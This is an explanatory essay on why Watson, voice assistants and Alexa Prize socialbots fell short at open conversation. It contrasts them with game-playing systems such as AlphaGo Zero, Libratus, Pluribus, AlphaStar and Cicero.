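An example with invented numbers shows how the formula separates Nixon from Ford. Suppose that β₀ is −4, that the two word-matching scores together add 2 for each man, and that the grammatical score adds 3.4 for Nixon and nothing for Ford. Nixon's total is 1.4, which gives a confidence of 0.80. Ford's total is −2, which gives 0.12. Watson would rank Nixon first and estimate an 80% chance that this answer was right.

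### When to buzz

At 80% confidence, a $1,000 clue is worth

0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = +$600

on average. For any confidence c and clue value V, the average gain is (2c − 1)V, which is zero when c is 0.5. Watson's default rule was therefore to buzz at 50% confidence or more. Many of the human contestants who practised against it thought this far too low, and some objected strongly.

If anything, 50% is slightly too cautious, because a player who stays silent leaves the clue to the others. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, work this out in chances of winning the game rather than in dollars. Let G be the gain in a player's winning chances from a right answer, and N the change if the player leaves the clue to the opponents, which is negative. A wrong answer loses G and also lets the opponents try, so it costs about G plus whatever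 the opponents then gain. Buzzing is better than silence when

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, which simplifies to c ≥ G / (2G − N).

For a typical human contestant facing a $1,000 clue early in the game, their simulations gave G as 3.25 percentage points and N as −0.96. The break-even confidence is then 3.25 / 7.46, or about 44%. This threshold can change sharply near the end of the game. A player with just under half the leader's score may have to buzz on the last clue, however unsure of the answer, because otherwise the leader cannot lose. Watson recalculated its threshold in such positions, which no human player could do in the time available.

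### Watson against the champions

IBM measured Watson by the percentage of clues it chose to answer and by its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. When Watson needed more confidence before answering, its precision rose but it answered fewer clues. Ferrucci and colleagues compared Watson with the winners of nearly 2,000 past games.

| Player | Share of clues answered | Precision |
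|---|---|---|
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner of a televised game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74 wins in a row in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The comparison slightly favors Watson, because a human winner's share includes only clues on which that player beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM tested Watson with nobody else buzzing. Jennings was also more precise than Watson. Still, Watson's figures were comparable to those of human winners, and no earlier program had come close to that.

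Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Because it could score candidate answers independently of one another, IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to 3 to 5 seconds.

In late 2010 Watson played 55 practice games against contestants who had reached the late rounds of the show's Tournament of Champions, and won 39. Ferrucci (2013), the project's leader, recalls that the match against Jennings and Brad Rutter took place on January 14, 2011, at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Over two games Watson scored 77,147 points, Jennings 24,000 and Rutter 21,600.

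Watson won by a large margin, but two games are a small sample, and it had lost 16 of 55 games to other strong players, so it could have lost this match too. Part of the margin also came from skills other than understanding clues. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, better betting, clue selection and buzzing raised Watson's chance of winning a game from 50% to 70%. Watson also had a mechanical advantage because it received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened and could press within about 8 milliseconds, while the human players had to react to a light or guess when it would come on.

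### The Toronto answer

Watson's most famous mistake came on the Final Jeopardy clue of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for the city whose biggest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second biggest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

A person can solve this clue without having learned how the airports got their names. *Like Watson, Like Us*, an essay on the match from the theatre Playwrights Horizons, describes its writer thinking of pairs of airports in American cities until one pair fitted. Because the category limits that search to American cities, a Canadian city never comes up.

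Watson treated the category as one more piece of evidence to weigh. This was usually sensible, because *Jeopardy!* categories range from plain descriptions to puns, and some mislead. The clue began with "Its" and did not say "city", so it gave the answer-typing programs little information. Watson's geographical scorer could determine that Beijing is in Asia and Sydney is not, but the result of such a check was a number added to many others, and enough weak evidence elsewhere could outweigh it. Watson did not require every candidate to be a city in the United States.

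Watson's DeepQA software estimated its confidence in its answers, which made it good at the quiz. Final Jeopardy requires every player to answer, but Watson had bet only $947, so its mistake cost it little. In a hospital, a low confidence estimate is a useful warning, but the doctor still needs an answer.

### What the quiz supplied

Answers on *Jeopardy!* are short, usually a name or a phrase that Watson could take from a text. The format had barely changed in decades, and IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound and categories the host had to explain. Every clue had a correct answer that somebody had already written down. Thousands of old episodes therefore gave IBM training data and a quick way to test any change. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and kept the changes that improved the score.

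Ferrucci and colleagues also tested DeepQA on questions from TREC, a research competition whose questions are worded more plainly than those on Jeopardy! In 2010 it answered 51% correctly without changes, and 67% after the team added components for those questions and retrained the weights on them. This is good evidence that the design could be adapted to another task with short factual questions and an answer key. In the games of the previous section, the final result served as a similar key, but medicine often has neither an answer key nor a final result to check against.

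### IBM takes Watson to hospitals

IBM turned to medicine immediately. In the week of the broadcast, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported the plan and listed the five things Ferrucci had wanted the quiz to measure: breadth of subjects, complex language, precision, accurate confidence and speed. A doctor could use all five, but they don't include following one patient through months of notes or choosing between treatments that each carry risks.

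In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) set out IBM's case for a system that would support doctors' decisions with evidence from the medical literature. They acknowledged that DeepQA would need adapting to medicine. The idea was reasonable, since no doctor can read everything published about cancer and Watson was best at finding relevant passages.

Adapting Watson to medicine was slow. IBM wanted its medical version to be an expert on a few types of cancer rather than a general practitioner, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, and a member of the team said the adaptation was "nothing close to a plug and play". Each new field had its own language and problems. Four years after the match, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* found some progress but no sign of the revolution the press had predicted.

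### The MD Anderson project

The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas. From 2012 the hospital worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor. IT Pro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) describes a system meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer or leukemia, to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital had spent $62.1 million when it put the project on hold in late 2016, and the system had not come into regular use.

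A university audit made public in January 2017 found that the hospital had not followed the rules for awarding contracts. The trade magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million had gone to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board. The audit covered only contracts and purchasing, and the auditors warned against reading it as a judgement of the technology, though critics often cite it as proof that Watson failed at medicine.

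A more practical fault was that nobody had updated the system to work with the hospital's new patient-record software. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* notes that it therefore could not use current patient data. Without that data, no advice system could have been useful, however good its reasoning. University officials did not blame the idea itself. *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that they told Xconomy the university was looking for partners to continue such work and that IBM could apply.

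### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries, is a better test of the technology. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments along with supporting studies. Its recommendations came entirely from its training rather than from those studies, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York provided that training. The health news site STAT reported in 2018, from internal IBM documents, that they had largely used made-up patients rather than real ones.

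One reason to train a program on made-up patients is that cancer treatment changes quickly. A panel of experts can write cases that reflect current practice, while old records show what doctors prescribed years ago. But a program trained this way learns what one group of specialists would recommend for the patients they thought of including. It has no data on whether real patients did well, and it may do badly with a patient whose combination of illnesses the specialists didn't anticipate.

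IBM's supporters could point to studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors. Doctors at the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore reported in 2018 that it agreed with their own panel in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They counted a case as agreement if Watson either recommended the panel's choice or listed it for consideration, which is fairly generous. More importantly, agreement is an odd measure of success. A good panel gains little from a program that always agrees with it, and when the two disagree, the agreement rate doesn't show which was right. A *Jeopardy!* response could be checked against the answer card, but judging Watson's medical advice would require comparing how patients fared with and without the program. Scientific American found that IBM had published no papers on how Watson affected either doctors or patients. One South Korean specialist who used it said it was at the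 "toddler stage", though he hoped to help it improve.

Another Watson product, which matched the genes in a patient's tumour to possible treatments, has a better record. In a trial at the University of North Carolina, it proposed a gene that doctors could act on for some 25 or 30 patients in whom others had found none, and the university's experts accepted about 85% of these findings, according to Diagnostics World News (2017). This again shows that experts agreed with Watson, but not that anyone lived longer. The task is much closer to the quiz, however, because a question like "Does a published study link this mutation to a drug?" has a short answer that is in a document and that an expert can check.

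### Technical causes and commercial ones

IBM researchers Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) observe in *WatsonPaths* that the questions in some important applications are not "factoid" questions, the kind DeepQA answers by matching passages to the clue. A description of a patient may contain a dozen findings, and no single textbook passage covers them all. When the IBM team asked medical experts how they solved such cases, many drew a graph that led from the symptoms to likely causes and then to a conclusion. The WatsonPaths system was designed to build such graphs by asking DeepQA many smaller questions. I think the lack of an answer key was an even greater obstacle, because without one the team could neither train the weights as it had for the quiz nor tell quickly whether a change had helped.

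Watson's failure in medicine also had commercial causes. IBM promoted Watson for cancer care before it had evidence of benefit to patients, and the publicity from the quiz encouraged hospitals to expect a finished product. At MD Anderson, loose control of contracts let the costs grow. More modest marketing and better contracts would have saved money, but they would not have given Watson a way to learn which treatment was right.

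In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics products of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed the business Merative. The sale is evidence that the health business had disappointed IBM, but it is much weaker evidence about DeepQA, because a large part of what IBM sold was data and software it had bought from other companies.

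## How did the first voice assistants work, and why could they not hold a conversation?

Watson only had to answer questions, whereas a voice assistant also has to carry out tasks. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company behind Siri in 2007. They wanted to build a "do engine" that would get things done, rather than a search engine that finds web pages, according to KSL's *They created Siri before Apple bought it* (2026). Apple later bought the company, but most people have used Siri only for simple tasks such as setting alarms and playing music.

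*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, explains in detail how Alexa handled requests. It describes the software that let outside developers add "skills", which are roughly equivalent to phone apps. Developers had built more than 25,000 skills by November 2017.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, wake me at seven, and make it earlier if it snows." The smart speaker constantly runs a small program that detects only the wake word, "Alexa". When the program detects that word, the speaker starts sending sound to Amazon's servers, which do most of the remaining work.

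Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The recogniser selects a string of words based on how well it fits the sound and how likely people are to say it. For a skill, Alexa estimated that likelihood partly from sentences the developer had supplied and partly from a general model that shared data across skills. This works well for "wake me at seven", which many people say, but less well for an unusual sentence.

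The next step is intent classification, in which a program matches the text to one of the assistant's commands, called intents. The best match here is the command for setting an alarm. Slot filling then extracts the details that the command needs. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to a function call in programming, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. The request becomes something like

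SetAlarm(time = 07:00)

and the second half of the sentence is lost. "Make it earlier if it snows" needs one slot for the condition and another for how much earlier, and an ordinary alarm command has neither. The classifier might also respond to the word "snows" and choose the weather command, in which case the user hears a forecast and gets no alarm.

The assistant also keeps a dialogue state, a record of the current command and the slots filled so far. If the user says only "wake me up", the time slot is empty, so the software asks for a time. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a cab and Alexa asks for the destination. A person given the snow request would ask how much earlier to set the alarm, but the assistant cannot, because it asks only about slots defined in advance.

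Finally, Alexa sends the completed command to the program that carries it out. For a skill, this is a web service run by the developer, which sends back text for Alexa to speak. The snow alarm would need a program to check the forecast during the night and then change the alarm. Amazon kept skills separate so that a bad one could not harm the rest of Alexa. While a skill was open, the user could not use Alexa's built-in functions. Someone who got forecasts from a weather skill would have to open it, listen to the forecast, close it and then set the alarm. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that keeping skills separate made conversation less natural.

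A developer could add a command for snow alarms, with slots and sample sentences, but another user might want to get up earlier if the trains are late. For an assistant with 50 actions and 20 conditions, developers would have to anticipate 1,000 pairs, each of which people can phrase in many ways.

The design still had advantages. A sample horoscope skill in Amazon's documentation has one intent, two slots (the star sign and the date) and four sample sentences. Alexa had to learn a skill from as few examples as this, and within minutes, because developers wanted to test their changes quickly. An exact matcher guaranteed that the developer's own sentences would work, and a statistical model handled similar wordings. This made the assistant predictable, which matters more than conversational ability for tasks such as setting an alarm.

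### Small errors over many turns

Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, so errors accumulate. Suppose that speech recognition is right 95% of the time, intent classification 93% and slot filling 95%. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84

so about one request in six fails. That is tolerable for single commands, because the user can repeat the request. A conversation needs many good turns in a row, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%.

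In practice errors cluster, because a noisy kitchen or an unfamiliar accent causes many in the same conversation. At the same average error rate, more than 17% of conversations would therefore have no errors. But an error does more harm in a conversation than in a single command, because later turns refer back to earlier ones.

### From ELIZA to the Alexa Prize

Attempts at open conversation are much older than voice assistants. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, searched a typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to one of them. One rule turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can turn a patient's statements into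 questions without seeming to know anything about the world.

In September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build "socialbots", programs that chat about popular topics. The goal was a bot that could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5 (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*). In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) expected this to take several years.

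When a user said "let's chat", Alexa connected them to one of the competing bots without identifying it. The user could stop at any time and then rate the bot from 1 to 5 based on how they felt about speaking with it again. Judges chose the winner in a closed final. In the 2018 final, one person talked to the bot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended when a majority of them thought it should.

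The table's results come from Amazon's reports on the five rounds, including *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) for 2020 and *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) for 2023. A 90th percentile of 14 minutes means that one conversation in ten lasted at least that long.

| Year | Winner | Rating by Alexa users | Length of conversations with users |
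|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.45 (average of the three finalists) | 8 min 8 s (90th percentile, finalists) |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.61 (average) | 2 min 18 s (median) |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.71 (best bot over seven days) | 14 min 19 s (best 90th percentile) |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.56 (best bot over seven days) | 12 min 7 s (best 90th percentile) |
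| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | 3.50 (best bot over seven days) | 9 min 8 s (90th percentile) |

None of these ratings reached 4. In 2023 the University of Illinois team wrote in *CharmBana* that no system had yet met Amazon's goals.

The judged finals produced longer conversations but lower ratings. Sounding Board won in 2017 with an average score of 3.17 and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds. Gunrock won the next year with 3.1 and 9 minutes 59 seconds, according to Amazon. Among ordinary users, the median conversation with the 2017 finalists was 1 minute 53 seconds. People in the finals presumably talked longer because it was their job, while users at home could stop when they got bored.

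The figures for the last three rounds are roughly comparable, and both ratings and conversation lengths fell even though the technology was improving. Users may have come to expect more, especially by 2023, when many had tried ChatGPT. The 2020 figures also date from a spring when many people were stuck at home and perhaps more willing to talk to a speaker. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the bots got worse, but the results show no steady progress towards 20 minutes.

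Ram and colleagues also report that analysts judged between 20.8% and 28.6% of replies during the 2017 semifinals to be incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The three finalists had reduced this to 11.2% by the final. At that rate, the chance of ten acceptable replies in a row is about 30%, again assuming independence. The finalists' median conversation had 11 turns, or about one every ten seconds, so a 20-minute conversation would have roughly 120. Even a bot that got 99% of its replies right would have only about a 30% chance of completing 120 turns without a mistake. People forgive some mistakes, but even the finalists made one about every nine turns.

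### How the socialbots mixed scripts with learning

Most of the early bots were collections of small programs. One program labelled the user's topic and intention, and others proposed replies. Some of these wrote replies from templates, and most of the 2017 teams did this with rules like those of ELIZA, a program then half a century old. Other programs searched a store of past dialogues for a suitable reply, and a few teams used neural networks to generate new sentences. A final program ranked the proposed replies and chose one for the bot to say.

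Sounding Board had a main program that managed the dialogue, smaller programs for particular topics or tasks, and a module for handling uncertain speech recognition results. Gunrock used learned models to interpret speech, but also checked doubtful words against a list of similar-sounding names from the current topic. In general, learned components did much of the interpreting, while many of the replies came from scripts and stored text.

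Ram and colleagues found that work on the user's experience, including strategies to keep people engaged, took the least effort and raised ratings the most. Teams that neglected it in favour of the science did not do as well. This suggests that a bot could earn a good rating by being pleasant and steering the conversation, without understanding much.

Scripts work as long as the user stays close to them. An assistant following a script about films can ask for the user's favourite, recognise the title and offer a fact about the director. If the user replies that it was the last film they saw with their father, the script needs a branch for that reply, and its writers probably didn't think of one. Adding more scripts has the same problem as adding more commands to an assistant.

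The Stanford AI Lab describes its bot Chirpy Cardinal, which came second in 2020, as an attempt to combine the flexibility of neural networks with the reliability of scripts. Emora, that year's winner, was designed to have personal conversations instead of just reciting facts. Several teams used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but Gabriel and colleagues concluded that such methods needed more research before a bot could fully rely on them in live conversation.

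Joining many parts also caused errors. *NAM from Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*, by the team that came second in 2023, explains that the bot may choose the wrong module to reply if a program mislabels the topic. The team therefore replaced the hand-written rules in its main design with neural networks that generated and ranked replies. The winning bot, *GauchoChat* (2023), used language models as its main source of replies, while third-placed *Alquist 5.0* (2023) still combined them with scripted dialogue trees.

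Johnston and colleagues note that the new language models still suited text better than speech, and that they answered requests but did little to encourage the user to say more. Teams also had to work hard to reduce delays, which are more awkward in speech than on a screen.

### Google Duplex and the narrow telephone call

In May 2018 Google played recordings of its program Duplex telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex spoke with pauses and the occasional "um", and the people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. It handled back-and-forth conversation much better than the assistants of the time, but only when booking a table, booking a haircut or asking about a business's holiday opening hours.

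Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias said that limiting Duplex to closed domains was a key insight, and that it could not carry on a general conversation. They trained a neural network on anonymised telephone calls. Its input included the recognised words, the conversation so far and details of the booking.

A restaurant booking is an unusually easy conversation because both sides want the same thing and almost everything they need to say concerns the day, time, number of guests and a name. These are slots, as in Alexa's commands, but here the restaurant's employee asks for them and the program supplies them. A few hundred calls probably contain most of the ways such a conversation can go, but no number of calls would cover everything two friends might say over dinner.

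Duplex passed a call to a human operator when it detected that the call had become too complicated. In May 2019, Google told the New York Times that human operators placed about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the software began. By those figures, Duplex completed about 64% of calls (0.75 × 0.85) without a person's help.

### What researchers thought was wrong

Soon after Google played the recordings, Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote in the New York Times that Duplex showed how little the field had achieved. They argued that Google had chosen such narrow tasks because nobody knew how to make a program that could do more. They thought a system would need knowledge of the everyday world and the ability to reason with it to converse freely, and that learning statistical patterns from more data would not provide these.

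Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose earlier work on answering questions helped IBM build Watson, called the assistants "so incredibly stupid" in an interview with Knight (2019), *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*. He argued that systems that learn from text find regularities in what people say but do not gain understanding. Even working out what "it" refers to can require common sense about physical objects. Children learn words while they see and touch things, and Katz thought researchers should study how they do this.

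Both criticisms were fair to the assistants of 2018 and 2019, but the proposed remedies, a childlike education and a hand-built store of common sense, proved unnecessary for fluent conversation. Katz doubted that researchers could learn much from OpenAI's new language model, which was trained on 8 million web pages. Larger models of that kind later conversed fluently, though Katz may still be right about whether they understand what they say.

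Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher who now heads a voice-AI company, gives a more specific diagnosis. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* (September 2026), he attributes Siri's trouble with follow-up questions to a design from an earlier era of AI, in which engineers listed the possible intents in advance. Siri could lose track of a conversation even if it had recognised every word. Mrkšić has a commercial interest in calling the older design obsolete, but the snow alarm fails for the reason he gives.

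The Alexa Prize also suggests that speech recognition was not the main obstacle. Khatri and colleagues report that Amazon reduced its word error rate for conversation by 25% between the first two rounds. Yet the second winner scored 3.1 in the judged final, compared with 3.17 for the winner the year before, and its conversations were 23 seconds shorter. The finals had different judges, so the comparison is imprecise, but better recognition clearly did not bring the bots close to the goal.

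Mrkšić also mentions Apple's caution, and Apple had reason to be careful. Unlike an assistant that speaks only prepared sentences, a program that learns to talk from internet forums can say things its maker did not expect. Amazon had to monitor the 2017 socialbots and took a bot offline when it found an offensive reply.

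## What does a game give a learner that a conversation does not?

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. The Alexa Prize teams worked on conversation for years, with Amazon's support and many real users, and no bot reached an average rating of 4. Much of the difference comes from five properties that Go has and open conversation lacks, some of which *Jeopardy!* also has.

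| Property | Go | *Jeopardy!* | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | yes | yes, for buzzing, betting and scoring | loose conventions that vary with the people |
| Fully visible state | yes, the board | partly: the clue and the scores, but not what opponents know | no: the other person's knowledge, aims and mood are hidden |
| Finite list of actions | yes, at most 361 points or a pass | for buzzing, yes; answers are open but short | no, any sentence will do |
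| Score a computer can calculate | yes, win or loss | yes, from an answer key | no |
| Simulator for unlimited practice | yes, over a million games a day | for betting and buzzing, but not for new clues | no, practice needs a person |

### What stops working without each property

A search like AlphaGo's needs fixed rules to compute the position that follows each move. MuZero learned a substitute for the rules, but in games where the same move in the same position has much the same result every time. People are less predictable, so although a program can estimate what someone might say after "How was your weekend?", its estimate of the conversation ten turns later is very unreliable.

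A search must also evaluate the positions it reaches. In Go, everything that matters is on the board, so a value network can give each position a single estimate. In conversation, "That's fine" may come from someone who is content or someone who is furious. A program given only the words has to assign both cases the same value, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

The policy network depends on the finite list of actions because it has one output for each possible move. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. This is the easiest obstacle to get around, because a program can choose its reply one word at a time from a finite vocabulary.

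Reinforcement learning cannot work without a score, because the training program has no basis for making some actions more likely than others. The search also has no results to average. The Alexa Prize did have ratings, but a person had to supply each one, two people could rate the same chat differently, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Developers can train a second network to predict what people will like, as they later did for language models, but its predictions can be wrong, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

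Self-play needs a simulator. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used 4.9 million games. Holding that many ten-minute conversations with people, one after another, would take about 93 years. Two chatbots can talk to each other much faster, but their transcripts don't show which replies a person would have liked. IBM had a similar problem with *Jeopardy!* because it could simulate betting as often as it wanted but had no program that could write good new clues.

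These properties tend to occur together, because a simulator is mostly the rules and the score written as a program. Comparing Go with conversation therefore can't show which property matters most. Games that lack only one or two of the properties are more informative.

### Knowledge that is not in the sentence

The hidden part of a conversation includes ordinary facts that speakers never mention. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, and neither states that an object must be smaller than its container, so the reader has to know that already.

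Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of these pairs, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to pick one of two nouns. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, while people score about 95%.

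Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema competition, in 2016. It began with 60 pronoun problems, which were easier to collect than true schemas, and the best program got 35 right (58%). Most of the others relied on stored facts chosen to suit the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took language models that had learned from large amounts of text and trained them further on similar problems.

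Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, later reviewed it with Kocijan and others. They concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but did not measure common sense. Some sentences were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can work out that "it" means the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. Other researchers found similar shortcuts in 37 of 273 sentences.

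Kocijan and colleagues saw a larger mistake in assuming that a computer must use common-sense knowledge to resolve a pronoun because people do. A model that gets the trophy sentence right may be unable to use the same fact to plan how to load a van. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks to pass the test without solving the problem of understanding. Much newer models may well have more usable knowledge than those of 2019, but a high score on these sentences wouldn't show that they do.

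### Poker and hidden cards

Poker has fixed rules, a score and a simulator, but each player's cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the two best-known poker programs, use rock-paper-scissors to show why the kind of search used in Go fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program must choose first, in secret, and expects its opponent to pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors each have an expected value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will play paper every time. The value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it, so a search can't assign one fixed value to the position that follows.

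Both poker programs learn instead by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. After a practice hand, the program works out what each option would have earned and subtracts what its current mix of options earned on average. It adds the difference to that option's running total, called its regret. The next time it faces the same decision, it chooses among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

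Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts 1 and a loss −1, and the program starts by playing each option a third of the time. If the opponent shows paper, rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. The average is 0, so these numbers are also the regrets, and the program switches to scissors. The opponent now shows rock. Scissors earns −1, while rock would have earned 0 and paper 1, so the program adds 1 to rock's regret, 2 to paper's and 0 to scissors'. The totals are now 0, 2 and 1, so the program plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. If both sides learn this way, their average play approaches a third for each option, which no opponent can exploit.

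This method depends heavily on the simulator to show what would have happened if the program had chosen differently. Nobody can rewind a conversation to see how the other person would have responded to a different remark.

Libratus, the earlier program, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm describe its three parts in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Before play, the first part computed a rough strategy for a simplified game that treated similar bets and similar hands as the same. During play, the second worked out a finer strategy for the later betting rounds and kept it consistent with the rough one. Overnight, the third added responses to bet sizes that opponents had often used but the first part had left out.

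In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four professionals over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), a margin very unlikely to be luck. The program could play only one opponent at a time. A two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and Libratus could aim to approximate it.

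That guarantee does not hold with six players, yet Pluribus, the later program, still won. Its search allowed for opponents changing their behaviour by letting each player choose among four ways of continuing: the precomputed strategy, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

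Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, and won 0.048 big blinds per hand with a standard error of 0.025. Over another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost. One was Darren Elias, who held the record for World Poker Tour titles, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, because Pluribus's margin against five professionals is only about twice its standard error. Pluribus also did not adapt its strategy to its opponents, so it could not take advantage of a weak player's habits.

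### Real time and enormous action sets

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, without taking turns or seeing the whole map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. It built each action in stages, choosing the type of action, the units to carry it out and the target, much as a program can write a sentence word by word.

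The large action set caused more trouble in training. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. Random trial is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps that make aircraft useful. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment on one map, a version trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 418 for StarCraft's own "Very Easy" computer opponent and 1,540 for the full method. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but unlimited practice was not enough in StarCraft.

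AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning in a "league" of almost 900 players, most of them saved copies from earlier in training. Ordinary self-play can go in circles if one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. To prevent this, the league included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others.

The simulator also partly solved the problem of hidden information. The network that estimated who would win could also see the opponent's side, but only during training. When the team removed this information in a small test, the average win rate fell from 82% to 22%. Conversation transcripts offer no equivalent, because they don't record what the other person was thinking.

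In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, using a separate network for each, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view similar to a person's. DeepMind (2019) reported that it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. That is roughly right, though it used only four of the seven maps then available.

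AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well it would resist people who played it repeatedly. KataGo's losses to weak players make this a serious gap. In July 2019, before AlphaStar's final results, Brown and Sandholm observed that people had learned through experience to beat the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs of the time.

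In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls one hero. OpenAI Five, the subject of *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learned mainly by self-play. Its engineers added hand-designed rewards for progress during the game, so it did not have to learn from the final result alone. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. Vinyals and colleagues, who worked for a rival laboratory, report that it also defeated 99.4% of online players. They add that OpenAI simplified some rules, allowed only a subset of the heroes, wrote fixed programs for parts of the play and did not restrict the system to a camera view.

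### Diplomacy and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each move they negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Promises are not binding, so a player has to persuade others and judge whom to trust.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta program that combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero inferred the other players' intentions from their messages and the board, planned its moves, and wrote messages that supported the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It negotiated only by text and only about the game, in rounds of a few minutes.

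Cicero is the closest of these systems to a conversational assistant, and it shows that a program can use open-ended language to pursue a goal it can calculate. But the game supplied the goal, the legal moves and a narrow subject. Cicero learned English from text that people had written. Self-play could not have taught it English, because nothing makes programs that practise only with each other use a language people understand.

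### Moravec's paradox

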